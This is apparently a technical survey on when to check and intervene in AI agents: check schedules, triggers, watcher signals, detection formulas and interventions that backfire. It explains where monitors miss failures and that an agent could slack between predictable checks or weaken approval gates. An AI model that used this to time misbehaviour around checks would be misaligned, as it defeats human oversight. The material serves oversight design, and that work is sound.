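Regular checks suit the researcher because one who slacks will probably still be on the project when the check comes, and so has reason to fear it. An honest researcher will often have finished by then, so the overseer can skip the check. A distant check is a weak deterrent for the safety engineer, because slacking may end the job before the check happens. Random timing works better for the engineer because the next check could come at any moment.

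If slacking leaves evidence only gradually, a second check soon after the first is mostly wasted, so the best random policy again starts with a period without checks. Regular checks are then best for mild versions of the safety task as well. But if the evidence fades once the worker returns to honest effort, as when a dirty kitchen gets cleaned, random timing is better again.

A coding agent with a complete log is closer to the case where the past stays visible, so the argument for random checks is weaker for it than for a restaurant. In all these models, the party being checked also knows the schedule and weighs what it stands to gain and lose. This describes a company or a contractor well, but experiments are needed to find out whether it describes a given language-model agent. A developer could begin by comparing the agent's work just after checks with its work just before them.

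### A trigger with a time limit and some random checks

The results favour different schedules, but a developer can combine a trigger with a longest permitted interval between checks. The trigger handles drift that the watcher can measure, and the limit covers what the watcher misses. Gleizer and Mazo call such a limit a "heart beat" for the system. Their type of trigger tests its condition at regular moments. If the time between tests is set to the longest interval that is safe on a fixed schedule, the trigger never checks more often than that schedule. They warn that a trigger set this way often fires at every test, so it saves no checks compared with the fixed schedule.

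The invented agent must be checked at least every 50 steps, so a trigger can help only by finding mistakes earlier. At that interval, a perfect watcher would remove the 0.1 agent steps per step lost to mistakes and add about 0.02 for the extra calls, which lowers the total before latency from 0.50 to 0.42. This gain is much smaller than the one-third result might suggest, because the 50-step limit rules out the long quiet intervals in which a trigger saves most.

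The 50-step limit also removes most of the savings from random checks, because those savings come from allowing an occasional very long interval. Suppose the effect of effort faded by 2% per step instead of 1%, so that a fixed schedule could have intervals of at most 35 steps. An overseer who chose each interval at random between 20 and 50 steps would just meet the incentive condition, but the average interval would still be 35 steps. A developer who wants some unpredictability for other reasons can still use this range, but it raises the total to about 0.65, compared with 0.50 for a check every 50 steps.

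Random checks are easier to justify when the time limit is long compared with the interval that incentives require, as it may be for company reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests combining periodic reviews of AI developers, which give a regular baseline, with reviews after a material change in risk. It also considers unannounced spot checks, which inspectors already use for nuclear material, food and drug factories, and restaurant kitchens. A review triggered by a change depends on the developer reporting it, and the developer and the reviewer may disagree about whether the change calls for a new review. A spot check needs no report, so it can find changes that the developer didn't think worth mentioning.

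## Choosing and testing the signal behind a trigger

Control engineers analyse triggers that measure the deviation itself. Nobody can measure how far a coding agent has strayed, so its trigger has to rely on a signal that tends to change when the agent goes wrong, such as repeated errors or a drop in the agent's confidence. How much checking the trigger saves depends on how closely this signal follows the agent's real mistakes. A developer can measure that from recorded runs before building the trigger, but it is easy to overestimate.

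### What a watcher can measure

Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, built a trigger for the shooting game Doom. A fast model picks a command every half second, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A slower model that reasons in text steps in when any of these conditions holds:

- The fast model has given its chosen command a low probability three times in a row.
- The player has hardly moved for 5 seconds, with no enemy in sight.
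- The game could not carry out three of the last six commands.
- At least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command.
- The player has reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds.

The first condition measures the fast model's confidence, and the other four measure its results. Robot researchers have tried many confidence signals. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), the robot's model generates its next movements several times from different random starting points, and the signal is how much the versions disagree. *SentryVLA* (2026) evaluates such signals alongside sudden jumps between successive movements. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, from the model's internal state, how far the model's action is from an expert's.

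A 2026 trigger by Hyemin Yang and others measures disagreement over time. As Zhang describes it, the fast model re-predicts its actions at successive steps using the slow model's last guidance, and the trigger calls the slow model when these predictions disagree too much. Yang and others report higher success than other schedules with the same number of calls, and 75% fewer calls on a real robot. The idea is attractive because disagreement probably grows when old guidance no longer fits the scene, so the signal may detect stale guidance as well as uncertainty in the agent's predictions. Zhang objects that Yang and others don't report the resources each call uses, which readers need to know to judge whether the trigger is worthwhile.

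Every signal has situations in which it misleads.

| Signal | Possible measurement for a coding agent | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Probability that the agent gives its chosen action | The agent is confidently wrong |
| Disagreement | Differences between several proposed next actions | Several actions are equally good, or all share one mistake |
| Lack of progress | Steps since another test passed | The agent is reading code before a large change |
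| Errors | Failed commands | The agent is reproducing a bug on purpose |
| Repetition | The same command many times in a row | The agent is rerunning tests after each edit |
| Scene change | New files, or a new kind of output | The change doesn't affect the plan |

Unfamiliar input does not reliably predict failure by itself in robots trained on many tasks, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Presumably such robots often cope with scenes they haven't seen before.

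### The probability at which a check pays

A watcher can combine its signals into one number, the probability that the agent has gone wrong, given everything observed since the last check. A check always has a cost, and it gains something only if the agent is off course. So the overseer should check when

P(agent has gone wrong) ≥ cost of a check / gain from a correction

Zhang derives this rule for robots and identifies it with a detection rule that Albert Shiryaev published in 1963.

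The gain from a check is the loss it avoids, which depends on when the overseer would otherwise find the mistake. If nobody were going to check the invented coding agent again, a mistake halfway through a 500-step task would lose 1,000 agent steps. A check uses up 20 agent steps, so it would be worthwhile once the probability of a mistake reached 2%. Since further checks will come, the gain is smaller and the threshold is higher. On the fixed schedule with the lowest total loss, which has a check every 100 steps, the probability has risen to about 10% when the next check is due. A 10% threshold is right if a correction saves 200 agent steps, the loss from 50 steps on the wrong course.

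If the overseer receives no evidence between checks and the error rate is constant, the probability depends only on the time since the last check. It therefore reaches the threshold after the same number of steps every time, which produces a fixed schedule. Zhang shows that a fixed schedule is optimal only in this case.

Evidence moves the check forwards or backwards. Suppose some warning sign is three times as likely when the invented agent is off course. Thirty steps after a check, the probability that it has gone wrong is about 3%. One warning raises this to 8% and a second, independent one to 21%, so the overseer should check after the second. A reassuring sign that is half as likely when the agent is off course would lower the probability at step 100 from nearly 10% to 5%. On cost alone, the check could then wait. (The best threshold itself moves a little when evidence keeps arriving,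 because waiting brings more of it.)

Zhang tested the rule in a simulation that compared a trigger with a check at every fourth step. Both used about the same number of checks. When all steps were equally risky, the trigger's success rate was only half a percentage point higher, and it used slightly more checks. When a quarter of the steps were much riskier than the rest, its success rate was 5.9 points higher.

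In a related test, Zhang replaced some of the trigger's readings with random numbers. The advantage was 4.1 points with none replaced and 3.4 with 30% replaced, and it was almost gone at 80%. A trigger can therefore still help when its signal is often meaningless, at least if the meaningless readings come at random. The simulation doesn't cover signals that fail repeatedly in the same kind of situation, as a real one may.

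### From detection quality to skipped checks

Most watchers produce a score but no reliable probability. The usual measure of a score's quality is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case that ends in failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a schedule offers a check at regular moments and the trigger skips those with the lowest scores. Let m be the share of failing cases that it skips, and s the share of non-failing cases that it skips. Zhang gives a formula that links them:

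s = Φ( Φ⁻¹(m) + √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula assumes that the scores of failing and non-failing cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with the failing one shifted upwards. The first term is the threshold's position on the failing curve, set so that a share m of that curve lies below it. The second term is the size of the shift, which the AUC determines. Adding the two gives the threshold's position on the non-failing curve.

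| AUC | Non-failing cases skipped if 10% of failures are missed | If 1% of failures are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% |
| 0.93 | 79% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% |

The first row also describes a fixed schedule with some checks removed, because such a schedule skips failing and non-failing cases at the same rate. The last column matters most for serious harm, and it shows how good a score has to be before a developer can rely on it in those cases.

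Zhang describes s as the reduction in all calls, but the proof derives it only for non-failing cases. The difference is small when failures are rare. But if 48% of cases fail, a trigger that skips the check in 79% of non-failing cases and 10% of failing ones skips only 46% of all checks.

Zhang also treats the formula as an upper limit for any score with a given AUC, but this is true only under the bell-curve assumption. A score that separates out half of the non-failing cases with certainty, and is no better than chance on everything else, has an AUC of 0.75 and can skip 55% of non-failing cases while missing 10% of failures. A score that instead separates out half of the *failing* cases with certainty has the same AUC but can skip only 20% of non-failing cases at that miss rate. The formula gives 37% for both. The AUC is therefore useful for a first estimate, but a developer should also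 measure the skip rate directly at the miss rate acceptable for the job.

### Confident models and accurate models

Bailo tested how useful the fast model's confidence is for deciding which questions to pass to a slower reasoning model. The test used 600 questions about which command to give in Doom, and a rule-based program supplied the correct answers. The slower model, which was right 69% of the time, answered the 30% of questions on which the fast model was least confident. Laya and Kev are small open models that choose from a list of options without writing out any reasoning.

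| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUC of its confidence | Accuracy with help | Gain over helping at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |

The most accurate fast model of the three benefited least, because its confidence was hardly related to whether it was right. Across nine fast models, each tested with the answer options in two orders, the gain closely followed the AUC (rank correlation 0.87), while accuracy predicted it poorly.

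The 15-point gain is somewhat overstated, because Bailo picked the best model and the 30% share on the same questions used to measure it. The gain fell to 13 points when Bailo chose both on half of the games and measured it on the other half, and it was 8 points with the options in random order.

The base version of Laya was right about nearly all fights and never about when to leave. Its confidence mostly reflected this difference. Among questions of a single type, confidence had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing. The trigger therefore identified situations the model handles badly, and a simple table of situations might have done nearly as well. For a coding agent, this suggests trying a rule based on the type of work before building a trigger that uses the agent's confidence.

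Results from live play were less encouraging. The player never reached the exit in 33 games. Bailo ran a control in which the same trigger produced a fixed instruction to explore instead of a call to the reasoning model. The player covered just as much of the map but died more often. A detection score doesn't measure whether a well-timed alarm leads to a useful correction.

### Forecasting with hindsight

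Of the 929 recorded runs of the robot system RoboICL, 443 failed. Zhang tried to predict the failures from the pattern of calls alone, such as how often the robot called its language model and how many steps it took between calls. The prediction had an AUC of 0.93 when based on whole runs, but only 0.62 when based on the first ten calls or fewer.

The first figure is high mainly because failed runs last longer. They contained about 70 calls on average, compared with 39 in successful runs, because a robot stops when it finishes its task. The final number of calls therefore predicts the result fairly well, but a trigger has to decide while the run is still going. By the formula, if 10% of failures are missed, the higher score corresponds to skipping 79% of the checks in successful runs, and the lower one to skipping 20%.

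Even 0.62 may be too high an estimate for later in a run. When Zhang used only runs at least twice as long as the portion observed, the AUC was 0.59 after ten calls and 0.47 after twenty, which is no better than guessing.

The signal also worked much better on some kinds of task than on others. Zhang scored each decision in the records separately and found an AUC of 0.74 in the benchmark's Open category but 0.45 in the Memory category. On Memory tasks, the trigger would tend to skip the runs that most needed a check. Across all tasks, it could skip about a third of the calls while missing a fifth of the failures, compared with a third of the failures if the same number of calls were skipped at random.

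RoboICL has its own gate, which reuses the rest of the last plan when a new call seems unnecessary. The gate cut calls by 33% to 48% on two tasks. *RoboICL* (2026) reports that the gate's effect on success varied by task and that the developers tested it only on the layouts they had used to develop it. On one task, successes fell from three in five attempts to two in five, but that is too few attempts to show whether the gate made a difference.

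Zhang's figures come from replaying the records. A robot that skipped a call would have acted differently afterwards, so only a live test could show how much the skipped calls would have helped.

### Alarms that depend on the clock

A watcher often adds up warning signs and lets old ones fade, so that a few scattered errors don't cause an alarm. The signs can fade with time or with each action the agent takes, and this choice matters a great deal. Modgil (2026) studied it in *Bistable by Construction*, using 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. The alarm tracked a modelled level of "frustration", which rose after errors and other setbacks and fell halfway back to its normal level every 150 seconds. The alarm was on whenever the level was at least 0.7. The records contained no times, so Modgil replayed them at different speeds.

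| Seconds between actions | Runs in which the alarm came on | Runs in which it then stayed on at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

Modgil got much the same pattern from a simpler alarm, whose level rises by 0.15 for each failed action, up to a maximum of 1, and halves every 150 seconds. This arithmetic explains the table. At the invented agent's 2 seconds per step, the level hardly fades between actions, so once it reaches 1, it takes about 39 steps without an error to fall below 0.7. At 60 seconds per action, the level loses 24% between actions. It would settle at 0.62 even if every action failed, so the alarm could never come on.

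A developer could cause this failure without changing the alarm itself. Switching to a slower model or adding a long test suite might be enough to silence an alarm that had been going off constantly.

Modgil also tried a statistic that counts actions instead of seconds. It adds 1 for each failed action, subtracts 0.1 for every action, never falls below zero and fires at 1 or above. It fired at the same actions at every speed, but it fired about 26 times in a typical run, so it was hardly more selective than the constant alarm.

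To make an alarm selective, Modgil had it fire only when the level rose past 0.7, and rearmed it once the level fell below 0.5. It then fired at most three times in any run. In one live run of 32 actions it fired once, although the level was above the threshold for 25 of them. *LM-X* (2026) uses a similar idea for robots, with an alarm that responds to a rapid rise in uncertainty and stops when the rise stops, even if uncertainty is still high. At slow speeds, though, neither Modgil's crossing alarm nor the original fired, because the level never reached 0.7. Counting per action and firing only on an upward crossing should avoid both problems.

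The first version of Modgil's paper claimed that real coding agents act fast enough that the alarm is always on. That claim was based on measurements of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, which took a median of 1.5 seconds per action. The corrected version limits the claim to the model, software and session lengths that Modgil measured. It also cites a companion study in which stronger models in a production system acted more slowly, and the shorter sessions ended before enough evidence had built up to keep the alarm on.

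None of the alarms reproduced the moments when people would have stepped in. On the one run with human labels, they matched two of the nine moments that at least two annotators marked, and both matches came from an alarm that fired almost constantly. One run is very little evidence, but in Modgil's earlier work, three trained annotators agreed on when to intervene only slightly more often than chance. It therefore seems better to judge a trigger by later failures, or by the steps needed to repair the damage, than by human opinions on timing.

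### The mistakes that cause no alarm

A trigger that combines several signals can still miss a lot. In *SPIKE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a trigger on 100 tasks in the farming game Stardew Valley. A planner that reasons at length makes the plan, and a controller with a small token budget carries it out. The trigger calls the planner when the screen changes sharply, progress stalls, actions repeat without progress or an action fails badly. It also calls the planner after four steps without a call, even if no signal fires.

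| Trigger setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Default | 18.0% |
| Calls earlier, refresh after 3 steps | 17.0% |
| Calls later, refresh after 6 steps | 15.4% |
| Default signals, no periodic refresh | 11.6% |

Removing the periodic refresh did more harm than any other change to the trigger's settings. It reduced calls to the planner by only 11% and saved no tokens, yet the agent solved about a third fewer tasks. Removing the entire event trigger lowered success only to 15.7%. Some larger changes, such as removing the planner, did more damage.

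The drop from 18.0% to 11.6% is probably real, because results varied by less than two percentage points between repeated runs. It probably happened because a plan can become outdated without causing an error or a visible stall. Jiang and colleagues say that the trigger can fail when progress is hard to see or when the game changes without much change on screen. The invented agent already needs a time limit to prevent irreversible harm. SPIKE suggests that a time limit also improves ordinary performance, and that four signals are not enough to replace it.

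### Tuning the threshold from late results

A threshold that suits one model may not suit the next, so a developer may want it to adjust itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, analyse a simple rule for a system in which several weak overseers restrain a stronger agent. After each decision, the system changes its level of caution:

new caution = old caution + η · (loss − target)

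The loss is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, each failure raises caution by 0.95η and each success lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so caution stays level when one decision in twenty goes wrong. In a trigger, more caution would mean a lower threshold for calling the overseer.

The developer often learns much later that a task went wrong, for example when a user reports a bug. Overman and Bayati prove that if every result arrives within D decisions, the average loss after n decisions is at most

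target + (A + D) / n

where A depends on the starting level and on η. If each decision is one task and reports arrive up to 20 tasks late, the delay adds at most 2 percentage points after 1,000 tasks. After 100 tasks it could add 20, so the guarantee means little at first. It holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that an opponent has chosen.

The proof requires that maximum caution prevents all loss. In the paper's system, maximum caution means that the agent always takes a default action, which is assumed to be safe. An overseer who constantly checks the hypothetical agent may still miss some mistakes. If the losses from those mistakes exceed the target, the rule keeps lowering the threshold until the overseer checks at every step, but losses stay above the target.

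The rule also requires the outcome of every task, including those on which the trigger never fired. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that such outcomes are often sparse in practice, and that a method for controlling an average rate is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A developer could use the method to tune the trigger for ordinary mistakes while keeping the time limit fixed.

### How to test a trigger

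The first stage uses recorded runs. The developer chooses the signal and its threshold on one set of tasks, then measures skipped checks and missed failures on another. To rule out hindsight, the developer can cut each log at the moment of decision and run the watcher on the shortened version. If the score differs from the full-log score, the watcher is using information it wouldn't have had at the time. Runs should be compared at the same step, and results should be reported separately for each type of task, because a good average can hide a type for which the signal points the wrong way. If any part of the watcher depends on timing, the replay also has to run at the speeds expected in use.

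The second stage is a live comparison with a fixed schedule. Both sides need the same agent, overseer, tasks and budget. The developer can run the trigger first, count its checks and set the fixed schedule's interval to match. The budget should also include the resources the watcher uses. If it uses 20 agent steps per task, the fixed schedule for the invented agent should get one extra check. Zhang recommends repeating the comparison at several thresholds, since a trigger may do better at one budget and worse at another. In a further group of runs, the agent could receive a fixed message whenever the trigger fires, as in Bailo's control, to separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the advice.

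The sample size is the number of tasks, however many decisions each contains. Decisions within one run resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If runs contain T decisions on average and the correlation between decisions in a run is κ, then

effective sample = number of decisions / ( 1 + (T − 1)·κ )

In part of the RoboICL records, 16,449 decisions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Treating them all as independent gave a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points for the share of skipped calls, when the real margin was about 3. Because decisions from the same run are not independent, the developer must keep them together when dividing the data into one set for choosing a threshold and another for testing it.

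Detecting a small improvement takes many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, a developer would need about 390 tasks for each schedule if the two schedules ran on unrelated sets of tasks. Running both schedules on the same tasks from the same starting states usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

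## Checks and interventions that make things worse

A well-timed check is useful only if the agent does better with the overseer's advice than without it. The advice may be wrong or arrive too late, or the agent may misread it. Even correct advice can distract an agent that was about to succeed. In the Cadence experiment, GPT-5-mini with an overseer failed up to 17 of the 145 tasks it had solved without one, though some of those failures may be due to chance.

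### Runs rescued and runs derailed

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, weigh the good that interventions do against the harm. Suppose an agent working alone fails a share p of its tasks. Interventions rescue a share r of those failures and derail a share d of the successes. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

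An agent that rarely fails therefore has little to gain from interventions and a lot to lose.

In one set of experiments, a small critic model predicted agents' failures with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted one, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On questions that require facts from several documents, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7's success rate was 70% without interventions and between 67% and 70% with them. The critic predicted both models' failures well, so the difference probably comes from how each model reacts to an interruption.

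Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps. An agent that had to redo its first action often abandoned a correct answer and began a needless search, which set off further interventions. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, the success rate would have risen by just 4 to 8 percentage points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

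Interventions helped slightly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. In a pilot, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interventions should help if the agent fails more than 82% of its tasks. In the full test, the success rate rose from 5.8% to at most 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of this kind, with about 50 tasks, before any deployment. That many tasks can reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but not a change of a few percentage points. The estimate of d is also very rough because there were so few successes on ALFWorld. Chance affects both rates too, because an agent run twice with no overseer will fail some tasks the second time that it solved the first. A pilot should therefore include a second set of unmonitored runs.

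Checks use up more agent steps when they distract the agent. Suppose one check in ten distracts the invented coding agent, and each distraction loses 200 steps. The average loss per check then doubles from 20 steps to 40, and the interval that minimizes total losses rises from 100 steps to 141. The agent still needs a check every 50 steps to prevent irreversible harm. The overseer can read the log that often but message the agent only when something is wrong, so that approvals never enter the agent's context and distract it.

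Language models may be quick to intervene. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had four models act as teachers while a small model worked through 1,500 problems in maths, debugging and brain teasers. The teachers saw its reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. They interrupted on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the small model would have solved alone. About 25% of interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse. Telling the teachers to intervene only when truly necessary made little difference.

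When the teachers could first read the whole solution and learn whether it was correct, they stepped in on 54% of problems, and only 1.2% of answers went from right to wrong. A real overseer can't know the outcome in advance, but it can wait for more evidence. On the 30 brain teasers also given to human participants, the humans interrupted less often and later than the models. The student was simulated and weak, and the role of teacher may encourage interruptions, so these rates may not apply to an overseer of a coding agent.

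### What survives the interface

Advice reaches the agent through some interface, such as a sentence in its prompt. Zhang separates the value of the advice from the effect of the interface:

realised value of a check = η · potential value

The potential value is the gain if the agent carried out the correction exactly. The factor η is 1 if it does so, 0 if the advice has no effect, and negative if the advice pushes the agent in the wrong direction. If a correction could save the invented agent 200 steps and a check uses 20, η has to be above 0.1 for the check to save more steps than it uses. If η is negative, no trigger can make the checks worthwhile. The formula is closer to a definition than an empirical finding, but it gives developers a reason to test the interface separately from the timing.

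Zhang tested several interfaces on a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, served as the overseer. In most versions, it generated a one-sentence subgoal from the scene, and this subgoal replaced the robot's instruction until the next check. Each version ran 90 times, from the same starting positions.

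| Intervention | Successes in 90 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Rewrite every 10 steps | 34 |
| Rewrite every 25 steps | 39 |
| Rewrite every 50 steps | 36 |
| Rewrite when the arm stalls | 43 |
| Rewrite when a progress check fails | 43 |
| Rewrite at a stall, undo it at the next stall | 54 |
| Choose among the robot's own candidate actions | 56 |

The five versions that rewrote the instruction without an undo succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 58% for the robot alone. Changing how often they rewrote it made no clear difference. The stall trigger made 55% of its calls on the three tasks with the lowest success rates, compared with 38% for the fixed schedule, but it still didn't do reliably better than that schedule. The progress check reported no progress 89% of the time, so it let nearly every rewrite through. It judged whether the robot was stuck, which doesn't show whether the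 new subgoal was any good.

The averages also obscure opposite effects on individual tasks. On one task, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 runs alone and 2 of 10 with a rewrite every 25 steps. On another, the same schedule raised its successes from 5 to 7.

In the last version, the overseer chose among three actions proposed by the robot's own model, which limited the damage a bad choice could do. But the overseer picked the third option 524 of 573 times. When Zhang shuffled the options, its picks spread evenly and the robot succeeded in 57 runs, so the overseer's judgement apparently added nothing.

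The version with an undo restored the original instruction if the arm stalled again after a rewrite. It succeeded in 15 runs where the stall trigger without an undo failed, and failed in 4 where that trigger succeeded. Alone, this result would be statistically significant (p = 0.019). But Zhang had planned twelve comparisons, enough that one or two could easily look significant by chance. After the Holm correction, which accounts for this, none was significant. The benefit of the undo is therefore unproven, as is the harm from any single rewriting schedule on these tasks.

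In a second set of tasks, with a different language model as the overseer, a rewrite every 25 steps clearly did harm. The robot succeeded in 48 of 100 runs alone and in only 6 with the rewrites, a difference far too large for chance. With the undo, the system reversed 1,296 of 1,305 rewrites, and the robot again succeeded in 48 runs. The undo prevented the harm, but the checks still took time and brought no gain.

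These tests poorly represent a strong overseer. In the first set, the overseer was no larger than the robot's model. The robot had trained on a narrow set of tasks, so the rewritten instructions may have been unlike any it had seen. The simulator also counted steps instead of seconds, so it didn't penalize late advice. A general coding agent would probably follow a new instruction better, but it could still follow a wrong one.

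### Predicting whether help will work

Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still need different responses. An expert might be able to save one, while the other is beyond rescue. The decision depends on the difference

gain from stepping in = expected result with the intervention − expected result without it

A failure score covers only the second term. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters on ALFWorld. They replayed recorded runs up to a chosen step, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting, each from the same state. They then trained monitors to choose between these options. The monitors in the table used the same information, learning method and kind of decision rule, and differed only in the quantity they learned to predict. Regret is how much worse the chosen option scored than the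 best of the three, where a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, before small deductions for steps and handoffs.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.51 |
| The result if the agent continues | 0.45 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.12 |
| The result if the expert takes over | 0.09 |

When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together all along the scale. Calibration adjusts a score to match real frequencies, but it can't separate the two kinds because it leaves the cases in the same order. In one test, calibration cut a confidence score's error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

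Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new tasks live, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. A trigger that used the failure score handed over to the expert in 48% of runs, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over in 35%, and 45% succeeded. That controller also used more information than a single score, so the live test doesn't isolate the effect of the training target.

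The set-up suits the method unusually well, because a text game can return exactly to an earlier state and the comparison in the table used an expert that knows the solution. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only to ask the same model to check its answer, the gain was small or uncertain. But the basic lesson is hard to dispute, since a monitor that has never learned what interventions achieve cannot tell which runs can be rescued.

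In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of intervention at every step but the last of 1,864 recorded runs, producing about 82,000 continuations. In one set of tasks, they compared 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty. The measures that best identified failing runs were not the best at identifying the step at which help would work. Intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered its average score with all four methods, by up to 0.32 out of 1. Part of that drop may be chance, because repeating the rest of a run with a perfect score can lower the score but not raise it.

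For coding agents, an alarm may mostly indicate that the task is hard. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that a score based only on how often other models failed a task predicted failure with an AUC of 0.92. Alarms based on the agent's log reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once the task's difficulty and the model's ability were known. Retrying helps when a run failed through bad luck, but not when the task is beyond the model's ability. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an invented agent that solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. An alarm that detects hard tasks would trigger retries that rarely work and miss the failures on easy tasks, which a retry would usually fix.

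### When control itself causes failures

An overseer that can block actions may also create the problem it then tries to suppress. Ziegler (2026), in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, built a small demonstration in which an agent searches for a file and a program called the governor supervises it. The governor has a strictness between 0 and 1, which rises to 0.75 after a failed tool call and can go higher. Each time strictness rises, the agent's next tool call fails with probability

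α · (rise in strictness)²

up to a maximum of 1, where α sets how disruptive the governor is. With α = 1, a rise from 0 to 0.75 causes a failure 56% of the time. The governor then treats the failed action as a mistake and blocks the agent from repeating it, even if it was the right action. The agent can spend the rest of its run proposing that action and being refused.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, success fell from 83% at α = 0 to 58% at α = 1 and 33% at α = 2. Ziegler's remedy was a governor that keeps a running average of the failures it has caused and intervenes less often as this average rises. At the middle of three settings, one such failure lowers the chance that the governor acts at the next step from 100% to 10%. The chance recovers to 37% after one tool call without such a failure and to 56% after two. With this rule, success at α = 2 rose to 75%.

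A hand-coded agent, which allowed more conditions to be compared, succeeded at α = 2 in 31% of runs with no governor, 19% with the strict governor and 40% with one that backed off. With a governor that acted at random, but about as often as the one that backed off, the agent succeeded in 30% of runs. So the timing of the restraint seems to matter, as well as the amount.

The experiment shows that such a spiral is possible, but not that it is common. Ziegler imposed the failures deliberately, and the software notified the governor of the ones the governor had caused, whereas a real overseer would have to guess. The six tasks given to Gemini were chosen to trigger the governor, and on one of them, backing off reduced successes from 8 out of 8 to 5 out of 8.

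Another simulation suggests that switching between modes of control need not do harm. In *Intermittent Control Is Not Diluted Control*, Ziegler (2026) compared control that acts before a disturbance arrives with control that reacts afterwards. The average control effort was 0.063 for the anticipatory mode and 0.071 for the reactive one. A system that spent half its time in each mode needed about 0.5% less effort than the 0.067 average of the two, probably because each period starts from the state that the last one left behind. The effect is tiny, about a third of individual runs went the other way, and the model is an abstract set of equations with no tasks or language model. The simulation also didn't compare control with no control, so it is weak evidence about how often to check an agent. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that alternating between two intervals can make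 a system more or less stable.

### Limiting the harm from interventions

After sending advice, an overseer should give the agent time to act on it. The invented agent receives advice 10 steps after a check starts, so another check that starts within those 10 steps reads a log the advice hasn't yet affected. If the agent needs another 20 steps to respond, the overseer should leave at least 30 steps between checks that lead to advice. It can keep reading the log in the meantime, and the wait should never delay a stop. In one of Vasudev and colleagues' tests, allowing interventions only after step 5 reduced the harm they caused but didn't remove it. The success rate was 53% with this rule, 51% for the critic at its usual threshold, and 57% with no interventions.

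Advice is also safer if the overseer can take it back. Zhang's undo removed the overseer's own instruction. Undoing the agent's last action is a different intervention, and was one of those that harmed MiniMax-M2.1. For a coding agent, the system could save the files and the agent's context before each piece of advice and restore both if the tests haven't improved after a set number of steps. Deleting only the advice may not be enough, because the agent's later reasoning can still refer to it.

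Developers can also limit how many good runs the overseer disturbs. Li and colleagues used past runs with known outcomes to set their trigger's threshold so that it intervenes in only a small share of the runs that would have succeeded without it. They combined this with a model that estimates how much intervening at each step would help, and scores rose in all 12 settings they tested, by 7.8 points on average. Backing off and limiting disturbance to good runs suit advice and routine corrections. An approval gate before an irreversible action should stay strict whatever happened earlier, because an agent could otherwise weaken it by making interventions fail.

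If a person takes over the work completely, each handoff has a cost, because someone has to read up on the task. Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back prevent control from passing to and fro over small changes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat this as a problem of optimal switching. Their supervisor pays a fee χ for each handoff and chooses a switching rate ν, the chance per unit of time that control changes hands. A high rate has its own running cost of κν²/2. If G is how much better the rest of the project would go under the other party, the net gain per unit of time is

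ν · (G − χ) − κν²/2

This is largest when

ν = (G − χ) / κ

as long as G is greater than χ, and otherwise the best rate is zero. Suppose χ is 50 agent steps. A person should begin to take over only when that would save more than 50 agent steps, and hand back only when the agent would save more than 50. Between these two points, whoever is in control keeps it.

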